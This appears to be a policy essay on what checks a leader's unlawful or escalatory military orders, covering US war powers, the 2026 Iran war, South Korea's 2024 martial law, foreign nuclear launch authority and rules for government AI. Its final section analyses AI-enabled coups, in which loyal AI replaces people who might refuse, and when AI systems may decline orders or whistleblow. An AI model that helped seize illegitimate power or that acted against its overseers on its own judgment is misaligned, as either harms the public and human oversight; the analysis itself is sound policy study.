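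The House can impeach a president quickly, but the president keeps every power of the office until the Senate convicts. The House impeached Trump a week after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The Senate trial ended a month later, after he had left office, with 57 votes to convict, ten short of the required two-thirds.

### Why courts rarely decide

A federal judge can order the defense secretary to stop a military operation, as Judge Orrin Judd did in July 1973. Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers had sued Defense Secretary James Schlesinger to end the bombing of Cambodia. An appeals court put Judd's order on hold. Justice William O. Douglas reinstated it on August 4, but the rest of the Supreme Court overrode him within hours, and the bombing continued until its funding ended.

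In these cases, judges usually avoid deciding whether the president broke the law. They may hold that the question is political or that the person suing lacks standing, meaning a personal injury that a court could remedy. According to the Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality*, an appeals court ruled in 2000 that more than 30 members of Congress lacked standing to sue Bill Clinton for ignoring the 60-day limit.

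Army captain Nathan Michael Smith seemed to have a better claim, since he was serving in the war he was challenging. In 2016 he sued over the campaign against the Islamic State. The trial judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the war was legal, as Just Security's *Judge Kollar-Kotelly dismisses Captain Smith's suit* reported. Smith had left the Army by the time the appeals judges ruled, nearly nine months after the hearing. They dismissed his case because too much time had passed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judges toss Trump war powers case*.

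Courts might become more willing to rule if Congress and the president openly disagreed. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), Justice Lewis Powell suggested that judges should wait until the two branches had reached a "constitutional impasse". Anderson argues that a resolution from both chambers is good evidence of one, even if it isn't legally binding. Experts in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, a summary of a seminar for congressional staff, thought that a service member would have the best claim to standing to sue and that Congress as an institution might also have one.

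Courts can move fast. In 1952 the Supreme Court took less than two months to strike down Harry Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills. But a judge can't rule on an order until somebody who knows about it sues.

### The Twenty-fifth Amendment

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, is the only procedure that can take command away from a living president within minutes. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments (eight of fifteen) send the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate a letter declaring that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". The vice president then immediately becomes acting president.

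What happens next depends on whether the president disagrees:

1. The president can write to the same two congressional leaders that there is no inability.
2. The vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to object. If they don't, the president takes the powers back. Most scholars think the vice president stays in charge during those four days, but the wording could be clearer.
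3. If they do object, Congress has to meet within 48 hours, unless it is already in session, and normally has 21 days to decide.
4. The vice president stays on as acting president only if two-thirds of *both* chambers vote that the president is unable to serve. Otherwise the president returns to power.

So sidelining a president this way for a few weeks is easier than keeping him out, which takes more votes in the House than impeachment does.

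Nobody has ever used section 4 of the 25th Amendment. In January 2021 the House voted to urge Vice President Mike Pence to use it, but he had already refused, and the cabinet can't invoke it without the vice president. A president can't fire the vice president but can fire department heads, and it isn't settled whether their acting replacements would have a vote. Congress could pass a law giving the cabinet's role to another body, such as a panel of doctors. It has never done so, and the vice president would still have to agree.

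The Twenty-fifth Amendment doesn't define "unable". It clearly covers a president in a coma and probably one who is delusional. A sober president who orders a rash strike is a much harder case, since the drafters were thinking of incapacity and not bad judgment.

### Government lawyers

A lawyer at the White House, the Pentagon or the Justice Department can, if asked, tell the president within minutes that an order is illegal, but cannot block it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has the most influence. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the office in 2003 and 2004, calls its opinions on the use of force "famously promiscuously permissive" in *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* (Executive Functions).

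Soon after the Iran war began, Goldsmith argued in Executive Functions that government lawyers would not stop Trump from using nuclear weapons there. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel asks whether a use of force serves an important national interest, and Goldsmith finds it hard to see how anyone would apply that test to a nuclear strike. He writes that most international lawyers would consider most or all nuclear strikes in that war illegal. But Brookings notes that the office, in its opinion on the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, maintained that a president may act even when international law forbids it.

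Goldsmith also doubts that the lawyers would try. He thinks this administration, more than any before it, "is organized to bless the president's policies and legal determinations". When Trump determined that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, the office accepted this without question and approved strikes on boats. The Maduro opinion was even more deferential. According to Just Security, it set out the arguments and left the president to decide whether the operation was constitutional.

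All this evidence comes from conventional operations, and a lawyer who would approve sinking a boat might object to a nuclear attack. But the president could reject that advice or ask another lawyer. Goldsmith accepts that a subordinate might disobey and risk a court-martial, though he points out that the launch system is designed to avoid that kind of resistance.

### The Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Congress had not authorized the attack. *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (Gringlas, 2026) reports that the administration had told a few members of Congress in advance. The Tuesday before, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spent an hour briefing the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. He phoned them again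 before the strikes and reached seven of the eight. The armed services committees heard only after the attack had begun.

This was more notice than Congress got in June 2025, when the administration bombed three Iranian nuclear sites without first telling the Gang of Eight, according to The National (2026). But the eight had no power to stop the attack. Members of both parties had already drafted resolutions against a war, and both chambers rejected such measures within days of the first strikes, Courthouse News reported.

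The 60-day limit passed around the end of April. The administration had conceded that hostilities began on February 28 but said a ceasefire on April 7 had ended them. Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, told the Brookings seminar this was implausible because US ships were still blockading Iran and the two sides were still exchanging fire. Trump did not withdraw, and no court forced him to.

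Opposition grew as the war became less popular. On June 3, after three failed attempts, the House voted 215–208 for a concurrent resolution directing the president to remove US forces from hostilities with Iran. The Senate agreed on June 23 by 50 votes to 48. It was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution under the 1973 law, according to the Office of Sen. Jack Reed. The two absent senators were Republicans, and the resolution would have failed on a tie if both had voted no.

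Before the vote on the Iran war powers resolution, Senator James Risch told his colleagues that the president "isn't going to pay any attention to it" (Congressional Record, 2026). He cited the Supreme Court and said no US forces were fighting Iran at the time. The White House said the resolution had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, who had introduced it, said it was binding (CBS News, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*).

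By late July the war had escalated again. The House passed another resolution, 214–208, and the Senate rejected a similar one the same day (Newsday, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026; Scott, *House Passes Measure To Constrain Trump On Iran*, 2026). The Senate rejected another on September 24, 50–49. On November 19 it voted 51–48 against a resolution the House had passed in September. Only three Republican senators voted for it, although their party had just suffered sweeping midterm losses largely tied to frustration with the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. During the debate, Senator Tim Kaine said Trump had never complied with the June resolution (Project Euthyna, *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51*, 2026).

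It took 115 days from the first strikes for both chambers of Congress to tell the president to stop, and he didn't. The delay was partly procedural, but until May majorities in both chambers also sided with Trump. The June resolution may still matter in court, because presidents defend their power to use force partly by saying that Congress has gone along with it. In July, Meeks and Representative John Larson proposed that the House sue Trump to enforce the War Powers Resolution, and in September NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, filed its own suit (Hurowitz, 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*).

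Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The parties still have to confirm their committee leaders, but the senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes its chair. That would give Senate Armed Services to Jack Reed, House Armed Services to Adam Smith and House Foreign Affairs to Meeks. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on Senate Foreign Relations, is retiring, so someone else will chair that committee.

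In a Democratic House, the new committee chairs can call hearings, issue subpoenas and move bills that Republican chairs ignored. The House could also authorize its own lawsuit without the Senate or the president, but it could not override a veto without many Republican votes. Cassidy and Swick (2026) argue in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* that Congress has no legal means of making a disobedient executive follow its statutes and has to rely on its control of spending, oversight and impeachment.

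### The bills on first use

The Congressional Research Service lists several bills on the president's power to order a nuclear strike. None has become law:

- **H.R. 669 and S. 192**, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike.
- **H.R. 3564**, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, also deals with first strikes.
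- **H.R. 2603 and S. 1219** would make it US policy not to use nuclear weapons first.
- **H.R. 8902** covers nuclear orders given when Congress has not declared war. The defense secretary would have to tell Congress about such an order before acting on it.

H.R. 8902 would restrict a president least, since it would give Congress a warning but no veto. Rubio warned seven legislators by phone about the strikes on Iran, which went ahead within hours. The duty to notify would work better if it bound the officers who send out the launch message as well as the defense secretary, because a launch order doesn't have to pass through the secretary.

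Lawyers disagree about whether Congress may restrict the president in this way. Opponents of such limits argue that a commander in chief decides how to fight, including which weapons to use, and must be free to stop an imminent attack. Supporters point to Congress's powers to declare war, fund the military and make rules for the armed forces. Congress already regulates the arsenal in detail. *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (Garamendi, 2026), written by a Democratic House member, notes that Congress regularly requires the president to keep at least 400 land-based missiles. This only modestly supports the case for limits, because deciding which weapons the country owns differs from deciding when a president may fire them.

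The executive branch has partly conceded that Congress can limit the president's use of force. According to Anderson, it claims an inherent power to use force "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it", but has sometimes suggested that restrictions might not apply in self-defense. A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would almost certainly call it self-defense. H.R. 669 would apply both when a nuclear strike would start a war, where Congress probably has its strongest case, and when an enemy is about to launch, where its case is probably weakest.

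A first-use law could matter even if no court ruled on it. A commander who doubts that a first strike is legal now has to argue about necessity and proportionality with the president's lawyers. Under H.R. 669, the commander could ask whether Congress had authorized the strike, and *Little v. Barreme* would support a refusal if it had not. The president's lawyers would reply that the law was unconstitutional, but the commander could cite an act of Congress. That is roughly what General Kehler asked for in 2017 when he told senators to settle the matter themselves.

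All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, but Trump could still veto them even if the new House and Senate are friendlier to the bills.

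## What checks a leader's order in other countries?

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers overrode the decree by a vote two hours and 35 minutes after he declared it, while the soldiers were in the building, and Yoon withdrew it before dawn. Nobody overrode his order for drone flights two months earlier, which courts have since found was an attempt to provoke North Korea.

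### Before the decree

Yoon, a conservative, faced an opposition majority that kept impeaching his officials and blocking his budget plans. In March 2024 he reportedly told a few senior officials over dinner that he meant to declare martial law soon. Defense Minister Shin Won-sik and the head of the intelligence service objected. Right after the dinner, Shin called Kim Yong-hyun, the president's security chief, and Yeo In-hyung, the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, to discuss how to block martial law.

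In September, Yoon moved Shin to another post and made Kim defense minister. Kim helped plan the martial law decree, and Yeo's command drafted documents for it. McKeon had told US senators in 2017 that a president who met resistance could replace the defense secretary. Yoon may have had other reasons for the reshuffle, but it gave him a willing minister three months before the decree.

At his confirmation hearing, Kim told lawmakers that talk of martial law was out of date. "Do you think the military would even follow the order?" he asked.

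### The night of December 3

At about 5 p.m., special forces units received orders to prepare for an operation. Their superiors told them that the situation with North Korea was serious, though an unnamed official later said the North's forces had not moved. At about 7 p.m., Yoon and Kim met the heads of the national and Seoul police and gave them a list of about ten people to arrest.

South Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law, and the prime minister and the ministers concerned must countersign the president's official acts. Before President Yoon declared martial law, the cabinet met for five minutes, and most ministers reportedly opposed the decree. He declared it on television at 10:27 p.m. without the required signatures.

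The countersignature was a kind of two-person rule, and it failed because the people carrying out the order did not check whether it had been countersigned. They took their orders from Kim. By 10:30 he was on a video call with senior commanders, threatening to punish anyone who disobeyed. About 1,580 troops and 12 Black Hawk helicopters took part in the operation.

Police blocked the entrances to the Assembly, so some lawmakers climbed the fence and others never got in. At 12:36 a.m., soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had ordered troops to "break down the door and pull out those inside" because too few members had arrived to pass a resolution (*Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, Asia Business Daily). Yoon and Kim reportedly gave that order at about 12:50, two minutes after the emergency session opened.

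At 1:02 a.m. all 190 members present voted to lift martial law. At 1:08 the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, told the soldiers to leave, and by 1:11 they were withdrawing. Yoon did not publicly accept the vote until 4:26, and the cabinet formally ended martial law at 4:30.

### Why the vote had force

Under Article 77 of South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly demands it. The president cannot veto the demand or suspend the Assembly, and during martial law nobody may arrest its members unless they are caught committing a crime. The US Congress's June 2026 resolution on Iran had no comparable force, and Donald Trump ignored it.

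The rule is also easy for a soldier to apply. A lieutenant in the Assembly's lobby would have struggled to judge whether the opposition's budget cuts amounted to a national emergency, but he could find out whether the Assembly had voted. The soldiers began leaving more than three hours before Yoon publicly backed down, which suggests that the vote mattered to them or their commanders even without his agreement.

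But Article 77 covers martial law, not military operations in general. It works because martial law is a continuing state that someone can end. A missile strike or cross-border raid would probably be over before the Assembly met, and the article wouldn't let lawmakers cancel it anyway.

### Refusing and stalling

At 10:53 p.m. Yoon phoned Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the intelligence service, and told him to help Yeo's command arrest Yoon's opponents. Yoon fired Hong, who testified that he had refused after hearing the names.

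The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, is harder to classify. He told lawmakers he had ignored Yeo's request to track down politicians. But according to the Constitutional Court, he ordered the complete blockade of the Assembly on a night when Yoon phoned him six times.

Other people delayed carrying out their orders. Yeo's troops were told to raid the election commission, which Yoon suspected of rigging an election. Some drove slowly or stopped at rest areas on the way. Others, according to an opposition lawmaker, arrived and then went to a convenience store to eat instant noodles. The same lawmaker reported that a brigadier general had assaulted a major who questioned the order and forced him onto a bus. By that account, the soldiers who went to the store delayed the raid more than the major who objected openly.

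That complicates the case for open refusal. When someone objects openly, a determined leader learns whom to replace. Stalling avoids this, though it would usually be a bad way to run an army. It helped here because the soldiers were delaying until somebody else could lawfully decide. If no vote had been coming, they would eventually have run out of ways to delay.

The Constitutional Court said the Assembly could vote promptly thanks to "citizens' resistance and the passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. It also said this did not make Yoon's violations any less serious.

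### How much of it was luck?

The Assembly's legal power was there by design. So was the low threshold of 151 votes, which needed nobody's permission outside the chamber.

It was luck that Yoon's opponents already held a majority in the Assembly. Some members of his own party joined them in opposing the decree, but when the Assembly first tried to impeach him four days later, his party boycotted the vote and the motion failed. If his party had controlled the Assembly in December, the decree might well have lasted longer than a night.

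Yoon also made mistakes. He announced the decree on television before his troops had secured the building, so lawmakers and protesters knew where to go. Enough members were nearby to get there within two and a half hours, which might not have been true during a holiday. Even then it was close, with only 12 minutes between the reported order to drag them out and the vote.

The soldiers' reluctance was only partly luck. South Korea had lived under military rule until the 1980s, and Kim's question at his hearing suggests that people expected resistance. But no procedure required soldiers to wait for the Assembly, and different officers, or AI systems that went straight to the target, might have carried out the order.

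### Removing and prosecuting Yoon

The vote ended martial law, but Yoon remained in command of the armed forces for another ten days. On December 7 only 195 members took part in the first impeachment vote, five short of the 200 needed. On December 14 the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes. Unlike a US impeachment, this suspended him immediately, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo took over.

The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove him for good. Yoon argued that martial law was a political question outside the court's reach, and that he had only meant it as a warning to the opposition. The court rejected both arguments, and all eight justices voted to remove him on April 4, 2025, 111 days after the case began. In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, the Korean judge Eungi Hong points out that removal needs six votes, that one of the nine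 seats was empty, and that two more justices were about to retire. If the court had ruled two weeks later with only six justices, a single dissent could have kept Yoon in office.

Criminal courts have since punished Yoon for skipping the cabinet procedure. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against him. His crimes included violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation afterward to hide the lapse, and using his security forces to resist arrest, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026). In a separate case, a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (EconoTimes,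 2026).

Han's case matters for designing a consent rule because Yoon needed his signature, among others. On November 19, 2026, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court, which had sentenced Han to 15 years. The justices distinguished between his actions before and after the declaration, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026). Before it, he had suggested a cabinet meeting and helped to summon ministers. Prosecutors saw this as an effort to make the decree look properly debated, but the justices held that prosecutors had not proved that claim, as ABC News reported in *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-PM* (2026).

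After the declaration, Han pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed blockading the Assembly, which the court treated as taking part in the insurrection. He later signed a backdated proclamation and then had it destroyed. Requiring a second official's signature is a poor safeguard if that official is willing to sign afterward.

### Drones over Pyongyang

In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over its capital three times to drop propaganda leaflets. Kim, the South's defense minister, issued a vague denial, and his ministry then refused to confirm or deny the accusation. Tensions rose, but no fighting followed, according to ABC News' *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026).

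Prosecutors later accused Yoon of ordering the flights to create a warlike situation that would justify martial law. His lawyers replied that the flights were a legitimate response to the thousands of trash-carrying balloons North Korea had sent south that year.

On June 12, 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sided with the prosecutors and found that the defendants had wanted to "prompt an armed provocation, such as a local conflict", or at least a security crisis. It also found that they had exposed South Korean military assets to the North, which could then improve its defenses. Yoon and Kim were each sentenced to 30 years in prison, and Yeo to 15 (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case*, 2026). The head of the Drone Operations Command received a suspended sentence.

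On December 4 an appeals court cut Yoon's and Kim's terms to 23 years and Yeo's to ten. It interpreted the crime of "benefiting the enemy" more narrowly, requiring prosecutors to show actual damage to the country's military interests. Prosecutors had pointed to a drone crash that exposed classified information, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The judges still found that Yoon had approved the flights to prepare for martial law, and called the plan to provoke the North "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

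We can learn more about escalatory orders from the drone flights than from the decree, and the flights are much less reassuring. Martial law is public by nature, but the flights were secret, so the Assembly had nothing to vote on. The first judgment came 20 months after the flights.

Subordinates also had less to object to. If Yoon's only aim had been to answer the balloons, the same flight along the same route might have been lawful. It was criminal largely because of his motive, which a drone operator could not tell from the order. The appeals court's interpretation makes criminality even harder to judge in advance, because guilt on that charge depends partly on whether the operation does damage. An officer who suspected the motive would have needed evidence from inside Yoon's circle and somewhere outside the chain of command to take it.

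### Launch authority in other nuclear states

Several people may handle a nuclear order even though only one decides. A second person's consent is a real check only if their refusal stops the order. If the leader can send the order through someone else, the second person only transmits it.

Under France's published defense code, the president gives the order to use nuclear weapons and the chief of the defense staff has it carried out, so the chief's role is to transmit the order. The code is a reliable source for who holds the authority, but not for how a general would react to a president who seemed deranged.

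The British government says that only the prime minister can authorize a nuclear strike. Officers verify the order and pass it to a submarine, and no published rule gives them a veto. A prime minister needs Parliament's confidence and so can lose office faster than a US president, but not within the minutes a launch might take.

Each new prime minister also writes sealed letters to the commanders of the four missile submarines. A commander would open the letter if an attack had destroyed the government, and so would have nobody to ask if he or she doubted it. The letters' existence is well established, but their contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unread when a prime minister leaves. Former officials and journalists say the options include retaliating, holding back, joining an ally's command or leaving the choice to the submarine's commander.

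The evidence on Russia is weaker. Russia's official deterrence policy, which Vladimir Putin updated in November 2024, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Foreign analysts, relying heavily on former Soviet and Russian officers, describe three linked briefcases, held by the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. The analysts disagree about whether a launch requires a second briefcase or whether the other two are mainly backups. Even if a launch requires two, the president appoints the other holders and can replace them.

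India announced in a short government statement in January 2003 that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorize nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice and carries out decisions. It is unclear whether this arrangement requires collective consent, because the statement didn't explain how the Political Council decides or whether its members could outvote the prime minister, who chooses the ministers thought to sit on it.

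Pakistan's National Command Authority consists of senior ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister, and a 2010 law gives it a statutory basis. Reports that it decides by consensus, or by a majority if consensus fails, come mostly from officials and retired officers. Most outside analysts think the army has the most influence over the arsenal, and a constitutional amendment in November 2025 further strengthened the army chief's position. If the generals can block a launch, Pakistan has a second consent of a kind, but one that weakens civilian control.

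None of these countries has published a rule that requires consent from someone the leader can neither appoint nor dismiss. On paper, India's and Pakistan's councils come closest to sharing the decision, but their inner workings are among the hardest to verify.

### Where nobody stands above the leader

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear weapons gives the head of state, Kim Jong Un, the power to make all decisions about them. A command body assists him, but he appoints its members. If an attack endangers the command system, the law calls for an automatic nuclear strike under plans made in advance. This official text is good evidence of what the government wants enemies to believe, but weaker evidence of how its forces would behave.

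North Korea's courts and its parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, which passed the law, are not independent of Kim. A referral to either would go back to the person who gave the order, probably with the objector's name attached. An officer could still stall, as the South Korean soldiers did, but no vote would follow to make the delay worthwhile. Foreign governments might be able to act on a warning, but North Korean law would treat the officer who sent it as a traitor.

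A democracy can end up in the same position if a leader disables the other institutions first. Yoon's proclamation banned all activity by the National Assembly. If his troops had emptied the chamber before the 1:02 a.m. vote, South Korean officers would still have had a lawful body to defer to, but that body could not have voted.

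## What do current rules tell government AI to do with a leader's order?

No public US rule specifies what a government AI should do if the president gives an order that looks unlawful or dangerous. Current policy requires AI systems to operate within the law and under human control, but it relies on people to notice such an order and object. This becomes a bigger problem as AI takes over the work of people who might have objected.

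### Why a leader's need for people matters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that no leader has complete control, because even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers who can stop cooperating. If AI systems loyal to the leader replaced these people, the leader would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

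In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest. The president replaces people with loyal AI anyway, and the courts allow it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default. They think there will be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. They were writing in April 2025 about AI far more capable than any available then. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems before they think of seizing power, and a military that fears falling behind a rival may not wait for better safeguards.

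AI safety researchers often worry that an AI will pursue goals its users never intended. Forethought's 2026 paper on government AI points out that solving this problem would not be enough, because "even a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic" (a principal is someone whose instructions the AI follows). If anything, more reliably obedient AI would help such a leader.

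AI would probably remove more friction from a coup or a long air campaign than from a single strike. Yoon Suk Yeol needed many soldiers to impose martial law, and some of them stalled. A US nuclear launch already needs few people, and most of them have no way to judge the order.

Planning an air campaign used to take a large staff, any of whom could question the plan. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking humans out of such decisions makes it "easier for you to go to war".

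Friction also slows down good orders, and people often go along with bad ones. According to Forethought, one advantage of replacing people with AI systems is that the systems automatically create records auditors can examine. The records would help investigators after an unlawful strike, but they would help stop one only if somebody were reading them in time.

### What the president's AI memorandum requires

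President Donald Trump set the current US policy on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security work. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follows laws, government policies and guidance.

Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability means that people can monitor and correct the system. Neither definition specifies whose objectives the system should pursue. An agency could steer an AI toward strict compliance with the law of war or toward doing whatever the president wants. If the AI's objections annoyed a president, officials could use the same steerability to train it to stop objecting.

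NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This clearly rules out a remote off switch controlled by the developer. The requirement is less clear about refusals that the developer trained into the model before delivery. The developer would not be interfering with any particular mission, but the effect might be the same for a commander whose AI refused to plan a strike. The developer would be in a stronger position if it told the government about the behavior beforehand.

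As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. A developer that wants to keep its government business therefore has a reason to remove any refusal a president might dislike.

### Whether "a lawful objective" leaves room for an objection

Trump told the defense secretary to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". In NSPM-11, he defined that chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority runs "to accomplish a lawful objective". One could argue that an order with an unlawful objective falls outside the chain, and that an AI could therefore decline it while still respecting the chain of command.

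That reading is possible but weak. The phrase may only describe what a chain of command is for. It also refers to the objective, while the law of war mostly governs methods. A president who ordered a city destroyed to end a war would be pursuing a lawful objective by unlawful means.

The requirement that AI operate in accordance with "applicable laws" is a better basis for an objection, because it also covers methods. But the same sentence adds government policies and guidance, and has no rule for what an AI should do if they conflict with the law. The instructions for the military robots in Forethought's hypothetical had the same gap.

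The memorandum also does not specify who decides whether an objective is lawful. A 2025 executive order makes the president's legal opinions binding on the civil servants who configure an AI, though not on the AI itself. Those officials would have trouble justifying an AI that applied a stricter reading of the law than the president's.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy group, says that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does make commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, but that provision does not mention the president. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. Agencies may have more specific instructions in a classified annex, which was due by early September.

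### The directive on autonomous weapons

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as pending in late July. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a report by the think tank CSIS, the Pentagon must now review the directive every year, the first fixed schedule for such reviews.

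The latest public version of the directive is still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop", but the text allows weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own once someone has activated them. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Those officials review the weapon and its intended missions, but not a president's later order to use it.

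The directive does require a weapon to stop or request more input from its operator if it can't complete an attack as its commander and operator intended. For example, a drone that loses track of a convoy might have to request input before attacking a different one.

If everyone understood a president's unlawful order and the weapon could carry it out, the order would not trigger this rule, because the problem would be what the president intended. If the weapon refused anyway, its commanders might call the refusal "unintended behavior", which the directive requires them to be able to stop by deactivating the system.

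The directive places the duty to follow the law of war on the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon. The official who spoke to NOTUS likewise said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This makes sense because a court-martial can punish an officer but not a program. But it also means that nobody has specified what the software should do when those people fail in that duty.

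Much government AI falls outside the directive, which does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that are not weapons. A language model that picks targets for human pilots would probably not count as a weapon. Forethought warns that no specific rules cover the military's general-purpose AI and that the Pentagon could rescind the directive at any time. According to Tan, the military also fields some weapons as "semi-autonomous" purely as a matter of policy, though they are capable of acting autonomously.

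The Pentagon has had trouble carrying out even the existing policy. The directive relies on a 2022 plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a congressional watchdog's finding that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten positions.

The Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single headquarters could apply consistent safeguards, but depending on how much operational control it gets, it could also make it easier for a president to direct a large autonomous force through one loyal commander. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to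 stage a coup.

### Who decides what is lawful

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

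Hegseth held that a company should not dictate the terms of military operations. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has much control over a supplier's policies. A commander also needs to know that a system will still work halfway through a mission. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects NSPM-11 to this dispute.

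Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the government, not private companies, should make military decisions. He said the company had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. For example, the government can legally buy a lot of scattered data about Americans, and AI could combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life.

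The dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may forbid legal uses. Both sides left the government to decide whether a particular order was lawful. A supplier that believed a president's order broke the law could argue that the order also fell outside an "any lawful use" contract, but it would probably learn of the order too late. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data about how agencies use their models.

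Anthropic's restrictions would have protected against some presidential orders, because they applied no matter who gave the order or what government lawyers thought of it. They would not have stopped a reckless strike by human pilots. The Pentagon's position, by contrast, is weak because it leaves the president's own lawyers as the main judges of what the president may do with AI.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

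Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, adopts the argument about lost friction. People who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and the constitution asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to cooperate. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power openly and through a fair process, and whether courts and elections can still hold them accountable. Claude must never help anyone, including Anthropic, to seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control.

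Claude may raise concerns, ask for further authorization or openly decline to take part. It must not deceive or sabotage the people it works for. Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because the company does not yet trust Claude's judgment enough. Claude may use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has set up.

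The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rank. It sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from developers and then users. A government agency would normally be a developer or a user, so even a president's order would rank below OpenAI's rules. Under those rules, nobody should use the models for war crimes, persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. Like Anthropic, OpenAI does not want its models to become whistleblowers on their own initiative.

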